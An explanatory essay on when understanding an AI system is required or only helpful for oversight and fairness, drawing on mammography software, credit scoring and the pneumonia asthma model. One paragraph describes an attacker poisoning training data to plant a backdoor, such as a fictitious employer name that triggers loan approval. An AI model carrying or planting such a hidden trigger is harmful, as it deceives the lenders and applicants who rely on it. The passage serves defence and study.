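# Understanding AI systems: when human oversight and fairness require it, and when it only helps

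## What does it mean to understand, oversee and fairly use an AI system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help people decide who gets a loan, which job applicants a company interviews and which medical scans should get a second look. Developers build most of these systems with machine learning. They have a computer adjust a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than writing a rule for every case. The model may work well even though nobody, including its developers, can say why it gave one person a high score and another a low one. Many lawmakers, engineers and philosophers have concluded that people must understand an AI system before they can oversee it or use it fairly.

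That conclusion covers very different tasks, from catching a wrong diagnosis to proving discrimination. Understanding is required for a task if no available method achieves the task without it. It is supportive if people can do the task without it, but less well, more slowly or at greater cost. Whether understanding is required or supportive depends on who is supposed to understand what, and on what oversight and fairness require.

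### Open to inspection and still opaque

Some models are easy to follow. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has used logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted factors such as the number of late payments. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the company gave interpretability as a reason for the choice. A loan officer who can see the weights can work out how much a late payment lowers an applicant's score.

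The weights of Meta's language model Llama 3.1-8B are public too. Anyone can download all eight billion or so and watch every multiplication as the model runs. But the model uses nearly all the weights to produce a single fragment of a word, and a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than two centuries to repeat the calculation.

Patience would not be enough to understand Llama's numbers, because they do not correspond to human reasons. Llama is a neural network, a model made of many layers of small computing units called neurons, and no engineer decided what each neuron should stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of such networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept may be spread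 over many neurons. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes how Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic separated one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which are patterns of activity that each track one recognisable thing.

A model is opaque if people cannot follow why it produces a given output, even when they can see every calculation. Secrecy is a separate obstacle. If a company keeps a simple scorecard secret, publishing it would solve the problem, but publishing the weights of a large network does little to make the network understandable.

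### Four things a person can understand

For oversight and fairness, understanding an AI system means grasping why it behaves as it does well enough to predict, judge or correct its behaviour. A person can have this understanding of a system's abilities and limits, its general pattern of behaviour, the grounds for one decision, or its internal mechanism. They can understand one of these without understanding the others.

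Understanding an AI system, overseeing it and using it fairly can be largely separate matters, as Transpara, a program that reads mammograms, shows. ScreenPoint Medical makes the program, and radiologists in several European countries have tried it in breast screening. It is a neural network that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. It also marks suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100. If any region scores 60 or above, the whole examination gets a 10.

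In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) ran the AI system Transpara alongside the usual two radiologists in screening 15,356 women in Germany. The doctors found 115 cancers. Transpara flagged 102 of them, about 89%, while the average radiologist caught about three quarters. Transpara missed the other 13, including four triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type. A person can learn something about the system's abilities and limits from these figures without knowing how it works.

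Understanding a system's general pattern of behaviour means knowing which inputs raise or lower its output across many cases. Lehnen and colleagues found that examinations with a score of 10 were never cancer when the score was based only on calcifications (small calcium deposits) with a region score below 75. A radiologist could use this pattern immediately, although one screening unit's experience is weak evidence for a general rule.

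It is harder to find out why the software made a particular decision. It gave the top score to one woman who did have cancer, but the region behind that score was in her right breast and the tumour was in her left. Without the mark, the score would have looked like a success. The software gave another woman, aged 65, a score of 2 and marked nothing, though one of the two radiologists spotted what proved to be a triple-negative cancer. In her case, the outputs give no clue to what went wrong.

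To explain that score of 2 fully, someone would need to know what the network computes between the pixels and the score, and which step failed to detect the tumour.

Researchers disagree about how these forms of understanding relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, raises the possibility that understanding one prediction and understanding a whole model differ in kind and draw on different mental abilities. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, separates "enabledness", knowing how to do or decide something, from "comprehension", knowing that something is the case. A radiologist who has learned to discount faint calcification marks has enabledness without much comprehension. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines understanding entirely by the abilities a person has. This definition is practical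 because abilities can be tested, while people's own sense of having understood is a poor guide. People often think they understand something better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, warns that this illusion can leave understanding incomplete.

### Who needs to understand

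Four parties come up repeatedly: the developer who builds a system, the overseer who monitors it and can intervene, the auditor who checks it from outside, and the affected person, who is subject to a decision made with its help. Their needs can conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) contrasts the rigorous formal documentation that regulators and auditors may want with the simplicity that end users look for.

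Only ScreenPoint, the developer, has full access to Transpara's weights and its training data, more than 200,000 mammograms whose details the company keeps private. The company cannot tell from either how well Transpara will perform in a clinic with other patients and other machines. Having the weights is also not enough to explain the score of 2.

The radiologist can read the image without access to the software's data or weights. In one of Lehnen and colleagues' cases, the software marked a region and classified it as a mass. The radiologists instead saw a distortion of the breast tissue there and sent the woman for tests, which confirmed an invasive cancer. They acted correctly on the software's output, but for a different reason than the one it appeared to be based on.

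An auditor of breast-screening software may never look at an image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without Transpara. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and the advantage held across age groups and levels of breast density. The researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports. These missing records, rather than the opacity of the network, prevent an auditor from checking whether the advantage also held across ethnic groups.

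A woman having a mammogram may not notice that software is involved. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the examination goes ahead as usual and the software is used only afterwards. Participants in *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* often mistakenly imagined that such software would replace the radiographer who takes the images. A short leaflet could correct that mistake and give the error rates, but it could not tell a woman why her own image got the score it did.

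Meeting these needs also depends less on "looking inside" a system than the image of a black box suggests. Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that operators mostly ask what a system is doing, and that many others who ask why it does so need to look at the environment in which it learned and works. For example, if a hospital's scanner leaves a distinctive mark on the images of its sickest patients, explaining the odd behaviour of a model trained on those images starts with the scanner.

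### Routes to understanding

Researchers call much of this work interpretability, but Lipton complains that the word has no agreed meaning. He finds that people ask for interpretability when a model's test score leaves out something they care about, such as whether a hiring decision is ethical or legal. He divides what they ask for into transparency, which is some grasp of how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which is useful information about its outputs that need not reveal how it works.

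A model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person could work through its whole calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. A weaker sense requires only that each input, weight and step have an intuitive meaning. A third sense, weaker still or at least different, requires understanding the training procedure, for instance by proving that it will always converge to a single solution.

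An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches an output. Standard examples are short scorecards and small decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Lipton warns against assuming that all linear models and decision trees are interpretable, since a linear model with thousands of factors or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

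Post-hoc explanations use a separate method to explain an opaque model's output afterwards, without changing the model. The most common type, feature attribution, estimates how much each input contributed to a result. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model that approximates the opaque one near that case. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published a year later, uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It credits each input with the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. For images, a saliency map highlights the pixels that would most affect the result if changed.

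A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome, such as "with an income £3,000 higher, the bank would have approved the loan". This is often what an applicant most wants to know, but it may reveal almost nothing else about the model.

All of these accounts can differ from what the model did. Lipton points out that moving an image by a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map. He is more worried that developers will tune explanations, deliberately or not, to satisfy the people who receive them. He compares this to university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often hidden racial or gender discrimination. Human decision-makers also explain their decisions after the fact, and nobody can check those explanations by inspecting the brain.

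The remaining route is to study a model's internals, meaning its weights and its activity while it runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to isolate features like those Bricken's team found, trace how they combine, and intervene on them to see whether the output changes as predicted. Barez and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural testing (judging a system only by its outputs to chosen inputs) handles badly. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

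### What human oversight involves

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the role and trained someone for it, so merely being near the system is not enough. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The EU's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems.

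Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, and show why with the example of an AI system that transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their ratings. In the real-time layer, a hiring manager checks individual cases, sees a warning about bad audio, and sets the rating aside to assess the applicant independently. In the systemic layer, a technician tracks ratings across many applicants and may notice that one group's ratings are falling, a pattern that isn't visible in any single interview. In the compliance layer, an officer judges whether the reported problem amounts to unfair treatment and can have the system stopped until the problem is fixed.

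The aims of oversight also differ in how demanding they are. The least demanding is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A more demanding aim is to detect individual wrong outputs. The most demanding is for the human and the system together to do better than either alone, which requires the overseer to know when to leave a correct output unchanged.

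This account explicitly requires overseers to understand enough to recognise when they should act, and to have the power to do so. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of the seminar behind the framework, add self-control and intentions that fit the role. But much of the evidence Gaube and colleagues want overseers to have comes from outside the model. It includes outputs that break professional rules, results that disagree with an external benchmark, and signs that the system now faces cases unlike its training data. The hiring manager, for example, needs to know that bad audio spoils the transcript, but she may not need to know what the network does with the words.

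### What fairness can mean

The interview system can also be unfair in more than one way. Group fairness means that some statistic, such as the approval rate or error rate, is equal across groups. One test here is whether the system underrates suitable non-native speakers more often than suitable native speakers. An outcome audit checks this directly by comparing results across groups, without looking at how the system works.

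Individual fairness means that similar people receive similar treatment. Two applicants who would do the job equally well should get about the same rating, even if their accents differ. Defining "similar" is difficult because somebody has to decide which differences between applicants are relevant to the job.

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, including the grounds used and the chance to be heard. An applicant might object that a faulty transcript should never have counted, or that nobody would listen to the recording when she complained. She could make either objection even if her rating happened to be right.

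An employer can satisfy one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the company adds a few points to every non-native speaker's rating so that the group averages match. The applicant with the garbled recording may still rank far below an equally good rival, and she still cannot find out what happened. Telling her that the system "considered her communication skills" would not help much. According to Lipton, a useful explanation in such a case must state reasons that could turn out to be false, and give her a way to challenge them and get the decision changed if they are false.

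## How can one tell whether understanding is required or only helpful?

Suppose a bank uses an opaque model to score loan applications and approves only those that score above a cut-off. The staff may have to switch the model off, compare approval rates for different groups, catch a wrong refusal, tell an applicant why the bank refused her, or repair a fault. They need to understand the model for only some of these tasks.

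Understanding an AI system is required for a task if it could achieve the task and no substitute, such as testing, statistics or an independent human decision, would do so to the standard set. Understanding could not, for example, have supplied the ethnicity records missing from the Swedish breast-screening trial. If a substitute would meet the standard, understanding is at most helpful.

The test starts with a specific task because nobody can assess a general demand for understanding. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complains that researchers offer "interpretable" models without asking what purpose interpretability serves or what the people who supposedly demand it want. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, treats interpretability as a means to ends that other methods may also achieve.

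### What the verdict depends on

The verdict depends on the task, the standard, who must understand what, and which substitutes exist now.

"Checking the model for discrimination" can mean measuring a gap in approval rates or judging whether the grounds for refusals are acceptable. A substitute for understanding the model that works for one of these tasks may be useless for the other.

The standard matters because a substitute for understanding may meet a modest standard but fail a stricter one. If the bank wants to catch some of its wrong refusals, loan officers can re-examine a random sample. To catch nearly all of them, officers would have to re-examine every refusal or have a way to tell which ones are suspect. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, note that statistical evidence suits problems where people can wait for some bad outcomes and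 then measure them. If the bank wants no applicant to suffer discrimination, such evidence comes too late for the first victims, unless the bank can test the model on past applications before using it.

The answer also depends on which kind of understanding a person needs. People explain their decisions without knowing what their neurons did, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that the law generally needs only this kind of explanation from an AI system. To find out whether race affected a refusal, the bank can resubmit the application with only the applicant's race changed. If the result differs, race played a part. The employee who runs this check learns something about the grounds for the decision but nothing about the mechanism. The check is harder if the model infers an applicant's age or gender from her shopping habits, because there is no single entry to change.

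Finally, the need for understanding can change as substitutes for it become available or stop working. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once researchers had turned both ideas into formal criteria. Better measurement can make understanding less necessary. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that companies might respond to better measurement by giving AI systems harder and vaguer problems, for which explanation could be the only tool.

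### Three ways understanding can be required

Some tasks consist of giving or judging reasons. A bank employee who writes "insufficient income" without knowing whether income mattered has not explained the refusal, even if the refusal was sensible. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines a chess player who makes the best available move because it leaves the board looking balanced. Nobody who knew that reason should take the player's advice on the next move. Contesting a decision also involves judging reasons. An applicant may accept every fact in her file and still object to how the bank weighed them, but she cannot respond to the bank's reasoning without seeing it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, finds "no good alternative to explainability" for such objections.

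Understanding can also be required when no other evidence distinguishes the possibilities that matter. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a public-sector guide from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, describes how an attacker can tamper with training data to plant a "backdoor". The trained model works normally until it receives inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, the bank's model might approve anyone who names a certain fictitious employer. Testers would notice the backdoor only if they happened to try that name, but someone who could read the model's internals might find the hidden rule without guessing it. Even then, understanding would be required only if the bank had no other remedy, such as retraining the model on trusted data.

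Third, a rule may require understanding even when substitutes exist. Such rules vary, and legislators can create or abolish a duty to explain without any change in technology. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an American manufacturer can be liable for injuries from a badly designed product regardless of how it chose the design. American couples had to prove wrongdoing, such as adultery, to get a divorce until states began to drop the requirement, starting with California in 1969.

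### Necessary, sufficient and merely helpful

Even where understanding is necessary, it may not be sufficient. A loan officer may learn that the model refused an applicant because her debts were high compared with her income. He also has to know whether debts that high justify a refusal, and he needs the authority to overrule the model if they don't. Robbins doubts that the applicant could tell whether the ratio justified the refusal. A model that everyone can understand may also be unfair. Lipton notes that simple linear models share some of the faults people blame on opacity. They don't separate essential correlations from spurious ones, and they don't account for what people consider fair.

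An average benefit also doesn't show that understanding is necessary. Suppose that in an experiment, one group of officers sees explanations and catches 70% of wrong refusals, while a second group catches 60% without them. The explanations helped, but the second group still caught most of the errors. Officers who decided each case before seeing the model's score might have caught 80%. To show that understanding was required, the researchers would have to compare it with the best available substitute and find that the substitute fell short of the standard.

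Finding that explanations barely improve people's decisions would not settle whether understanding is required. Buijsman reviews experiments with this result. Participants in such experiments were often no better at predicting what the system would do, which suggests that the explanations had given them little understanding. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the explanations they tested, but weak evidence about what real understanding would achieve.

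### The lender's five tasks

To switch the model off, the bank needs a working control, someone with the authority to use it, and officers who can take over the applications. None of these people has to know how the model weighs income, so understanding the model hardly helps. Leslie's guide lists override and shutdown mechanisms separately from efforts to make a system interpretable. Understanding could become necessary if the bank also had to decide when to switch the model off and the only warning signs were inside it. For a credit model, a sudden jump in refusals or unpaid loans would often be enough warning.

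Comparing approval rates requires only the applicants' sex and results, so understanding the system is at most helpful. If the bank approves 620 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, the gap is 14 percentage points. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that some subtle discrimination shows up only in totals, so a careful study of single decisions could miss it.

Lenders do not always make such checks. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) concerns Earnest Operations, whose AI models allegedly put non-white and non-citizen applicants at risk of unequal harm. According to the National Law Review, the state alleged that the company had failed to assess its models for discriminatory effects. A company can begin that assessment by comparing outcomes between groups, even if its models are opaque. A lender would need to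 understand its model if it had to judge the grounds that produced a gap as well as measure it.

If a loan refusal is "wrong" when the applicant would have repaid, the bank can never be certain that it wrongly refused her, because it never lent her the money. Approval rates don't show which applicants were wrongly refused. But an officer can reassess her application without seeing the model's score and reverse the refusal if he disagrees. Understanding the model is then helpful but not required. It could become required if the model used thousands of card transactions for each applicant and no officer could judge them independently.

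A refusal can also be wrong because it rested on an unacceptable ground. If the model counted the applicant's neighbourhood against her, an officer who agreed with the refusal for his own reasons would not discover this. To catch this kind of error, someone must understand the grounds for the decision, though resubmitting the application with a different address might be enough to reveal them.

Telling an applicant why a lender refused her requires understanding for two reasons. The task itself is to give reasons, and United States law demands them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees the rules on refusal notices, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write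 "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose she got 12 points for payment history and 20 for income, while they averaged 30 and 25. She fell 18 points short on payment history and 5 on income, so the bank lists payment history first. An opaque model may not award separate points for each factor, so the bank has to rely on a post-hoc explanation that approximates how the model works. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) warned that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of such approximations. It also said that lenders cannot use their failure to understand their own model as a defence.

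The bank could change the answer by giving the model a different role. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system automatically pays claims with high scores and sends the rest to employees, who decide without its help. If the bank did the same, its officers could give their own reasons for every refusal. American rules might still require the bank to explain the score. If scoring neither approves nor refuses an application and an officer then refuses it, the CFPB's commentary requires reasons from both stages. That seems to cover applications that score too low for automatic approval.

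**Repairing a fault.** Suppose the model starts refusing nearly all self-employed applicants after the bank changes its application form. Staff could bring back the old form, retrain the model or replace it, then test the result on past applications from self-employed people. They could do this without knowing what had gone wrong inside the model, so understanding is not required. It is helpful because it might save them several failed attempts.

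Developers who correctly diagnose a fault may still be unable to repair it precisely. Buijsman points out that they have few ways of changing a trained model's behaviour besides retraining it, and that direct changes to parts of a network can have unintended effects. Understanding would be required if two possible faults needed different repairs and no test could tell them apart.

### Where earlier accounts draw the line

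Leslie makes the broadest claim, calling an understanding of the logic and technical inner workings of AI systems "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness". But the bank can switch its model off and compare approval rates without that understanding. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) quote Leslie's claim and reply that outcome rates can show whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion. His claim is more plausible if "ensuring" fairness means ruling out every hidden source of discrimination, but today's explanation methods probably could not do that either.

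Leslie's practical advice is more moderate. He says the need for interpretability depends on the context and the stakes, and he recommends simple models where they perform well. He accepts opaque models for tasks such as image recognition, provided that teams weigh the risks and add tools that explain the outputs well enough to limit them. Such tools may identify which factors mattered without revealing the model's inner workings, so a team could follow all of his advice and still not meet his precondition.

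Doshi-Velez and Kim set a narrower condition. They trace the need for interpretability to "incompleteness", which arises when people cannot fully specify what a system should achieve or avoid. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as when engineers are unsure where a missile is but can calculate how unsure they are. A bank that wants a "fair" model may be unable to write down everything it means by fair, or to foresee every bias. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation when mistakes have no significant consequences, or when people have studied a system and tested it in real use well enough to trust it, as with those that prevent aircraft collisions.

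This criterion fits the comparison of approval rates well, because once the bank has defined the rates, it has nothing left to specify. It also helps explain why wrong refusals are harder to deal with, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a refusal might be wrong. But understanding is not the only remedy for incompleteness. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one of the ways to make such gaps visible, and a loan officer can decide an unforeseen case afresh without explaining the model. A formal guarantee can also cover part of the problem. For example, the bank could build the model so that a higher income never lowers the score, other things being equal, and rely on this without understanding the rest of the calculation.

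The criterion also doesn't cover the applicant's request for reasons. Even if the bank had specified its aims completely and tested the model for years, American law would still entitle her to know why the bank refused her.

Robbins argues that the demand for explanation should apply to decisions rather than systems. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. Likewise, he sees no need for a fraud-detection model to explain why it flagged a card payment, because the customer can confirm that she made it. A loan refusal does need an explanation, so he concludes that an opaque model should not make that decision.

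That is better than demanding that all AI be explicable, but a single refusal still gives the bank several tasks. It has to count the refusal in its approval rates, check whether it was wrong, and explain it to the applicant. Understanding is required for some of these tasks and only helpful for others. Robbins is mainly concerned with checking whether the refusal was wrong. He thinks the explanation is primarily for the person using the system, who must be able to accept or overrule its output. He grants that the applicant may also be owed an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake.

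Robbins then argues that an officer can judge an explainable model's reasons only if he already knows which considerations are acceptable. If the bank knows that, Robbins says, it can write those considerations into an ordinary program and has no need for machine learning.

But the bank may know that income and debt are acceptable considerations, and that height is not, without knowing how much weight to give income and debt. It can use machine learning to work out the weights from thousands of past loans, and the model does not have to be opaque. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends inherently interpretable models for decisions like these. If the bank used past loans to produce a short scorecard, an officer could read the grounds for a refusal from the applicant's points.

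## Is a proven record enough when nobody can explain the system?

A short scorecard would be a poor choice for the bank if an opaque model made far fewer mistakes. People rely on many things they cannot explain because those things have worked before. Several philosophers argue that people should likewise accept a good enough record as a substitute for understanding an AI system, even when lives are at stake.

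### The case for trusting the record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also made mistakes by relying on theory. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, believing that cutting out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that patients lived just as long after smaller operations.

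Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits the philosopher Alex John London with first applying this lesson to machine learning in clinics, in 2019. London argues that doctors have a duty to prevent harm to patients, and that less accurate systems cause harm because they miss diseases and send healthy people for needless tests. He adds that medical knowledge of causes is often too patchy for explanations to be a good safeguard. He concludes that doctors should not put explainability ahead of accuracy where such knowledge is lacking. He wants AI systems to pass the same tests as other medical interventions, preferably randomised trials that measure whether patients do better, rather than have doctors rely on a developer's claims of accuracy.

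Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make a more general argument, which they call computational reliabilism. It adapts an older theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They assume that no person or team can follow every step of a complex algorithm, and they argue that a post-hoc explanation does not help because it comes from another algorithm that would also need checking. But people can collect evidence from outside the algorithm that its results are trustworthy most of the time, and with that evidence a doctor is justified in believing, for example, the chemotherapy dose it calculates.

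Durán and Jongsma name four kinds of evidence, or reliability indicators:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the problem itself or a quirk of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of specialists in the field.

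This test is stricter than requiring a high score. Buijsman describes a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. Grote still finds the indicators too vague to use, since Durán and Jongsma do not say how accurate or robust a medical model must be. He also objects to their formal definition, which requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that got lucky. A system slightly better than a terrible predecessor could meet that definition.

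Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output but not yet in acting on it. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. The system's record of reliability is not enough to decide which risk to take.

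Krishnan reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people want interpretability for. Some want it for justification, because they think a doctor should not believe an output without a reason. According to Buijsman's summary, Krishnan replies that a reliable process provides the reason, so the doctor can point to the system's record. Others want it for reconciliation, or combining a person's judgement with the machine's when the two differ. Krishnan assumes that the person needs to know which facts the system considered. Since a list of inputs can provide that, she concludes that reconciliation does not require an interpretable model either.

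The argument about reconciliation is weaker. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge with a list of the inputs would notice this omission. But if the crime was unusually violent, she could not work out from the list how far to adjust the score, because she would not know how much the other factors had already raised it.

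### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers hoped that hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

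The team also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

The rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care because they were in so much danger. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others, so a model that fitted the records well would link asthma with survival.

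Testing a model on held-out data, which developers keep back from training, could not reveal the problem. Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 patients from the project, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. The asthmatic patients in both groups came from hospitals that treated asthma aggressively. Suppose 5% of them died, but 20% would have died at home. On the test records, a model that predicted 5% would look accurate and one that predicted 20% would look badly wrong, even though a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs the 20% figure. More records of the same kind would only have confirmed the 5% figure.

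The readable rule exposed the problem because someone saw it and knew enough medicine to find it absurd. Nobody saw the same pattern in the neural networks, but the team inferred that they must have learned it too. The team could have repaired the networks, for example by removing the asthma entry from the data, but decided against it because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women might also receive more aggressive care, which could lead a network to wrongly treat pregnancy as protective. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

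Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on some of the project's records. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The score is the log-odds of death, or the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. Each f is a graph that a doctor can inspect, and a few of the graphs show how two factors act together. A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, and one more point raises the risk to about 23%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least a point. The model had 56 of these terms, and the one for asthma again lowered the risk. Doctors could delete or redraw that graph.

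The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected, but had not confirmed, that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care. If they are right, the team in the 1990s had good reason to worry about unseen patterns. But that team had readable models and did not recognise either problem, so a readable model does not guarantee that people will notice its flaws.

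### Could a trial or an expert have found the problem?

A reliabilist can reply that the researchers had tested the model for the wrong job. Caruana (2022) says in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know who will die under the usual care, and the model predicts that well. The reply is correct, but it requires someone to notice the difference between the two jobs and find a test for the second.

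A randomised trial of the model's advice might have revealed the problem with asthmatic patients. If hospitals had sent these patients home on the model's advice, more of them would probably have died, and the researchers could have counted the deaths. But the researchers could still have missed the pattern if the model helped most other patients and they looked only at the average. Discovering the problem this way would also have harmed patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical.

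A hospital could have tested a neural network more safely by running it silently and recording its advice while doctors decided as usual. The researchers could then have looked for patients whom the doctors rushed to intensive care but the network would have sent home. A doctor could also have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and seen the predicted risk fall. Each record had only 46 entries, so someone could have tested every entry this way.

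That method becomes impractical for larger models. With 46 entries, there are 1,035 pairs to test. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 entries for each patient. That makes about 7.8 million pairs, not counting combinations of three entries.

Experts might have found the asthma problem without examining a model, if someone had asked them which pneumonia patients get special treatment. Durán and Jongsma could therefore say that their account handles the case, because expert knowledge is one of their indicators and experts knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But before experts can use that knowledge to reject a pattern in the model, someone has to find the pattern and they have to learn which inputs raise or lower the model's predictions, which is already a form of understanding.

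People could discover the asthma problem without understanding the networks' internals, but they had to understand either the model's general pattern of behaviour or how hospitals had produced the records. A readable model helped because it showed the pattern to people who had not thought to look for it.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

London's argument is strongest if readable models are less accurate, but Rudin calls it a myth that they have to be. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as tables of ages, test results and past payments, in which each entry already means something. With such data, she says, much simpler models often perform about as well as complex ones.

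One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. When her team ran different algorithms on a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, then finding and correcting mistakes in the data. Its most accurate models were also simple. This suggests readability can improve accuracy by helping people see what is wrong with their data.

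Rudin also compares COMPAS with a three-rule model. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, nearly three quarters of the forms will contain at least one error.

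The hospital models also support her view. On the pneumonia records, the readable model had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, and the readable model recovered most of that advantage. On readmissions, the readable model practically tied with the best opaque method, at 0.783. But it had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could look at the few that mattered most for one patient but could hardly read them all. Caruana and colleagues discussed only three patients and six terms for each.

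According to Buijsman, four later studies from 2020 to 2022, including work on public policy and fraud detection, found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that making a model more complex does not make its outputs less explainable, since a very long explanation is still an explanation. Added complexity can make the explanation harder to understand, though, so any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding.

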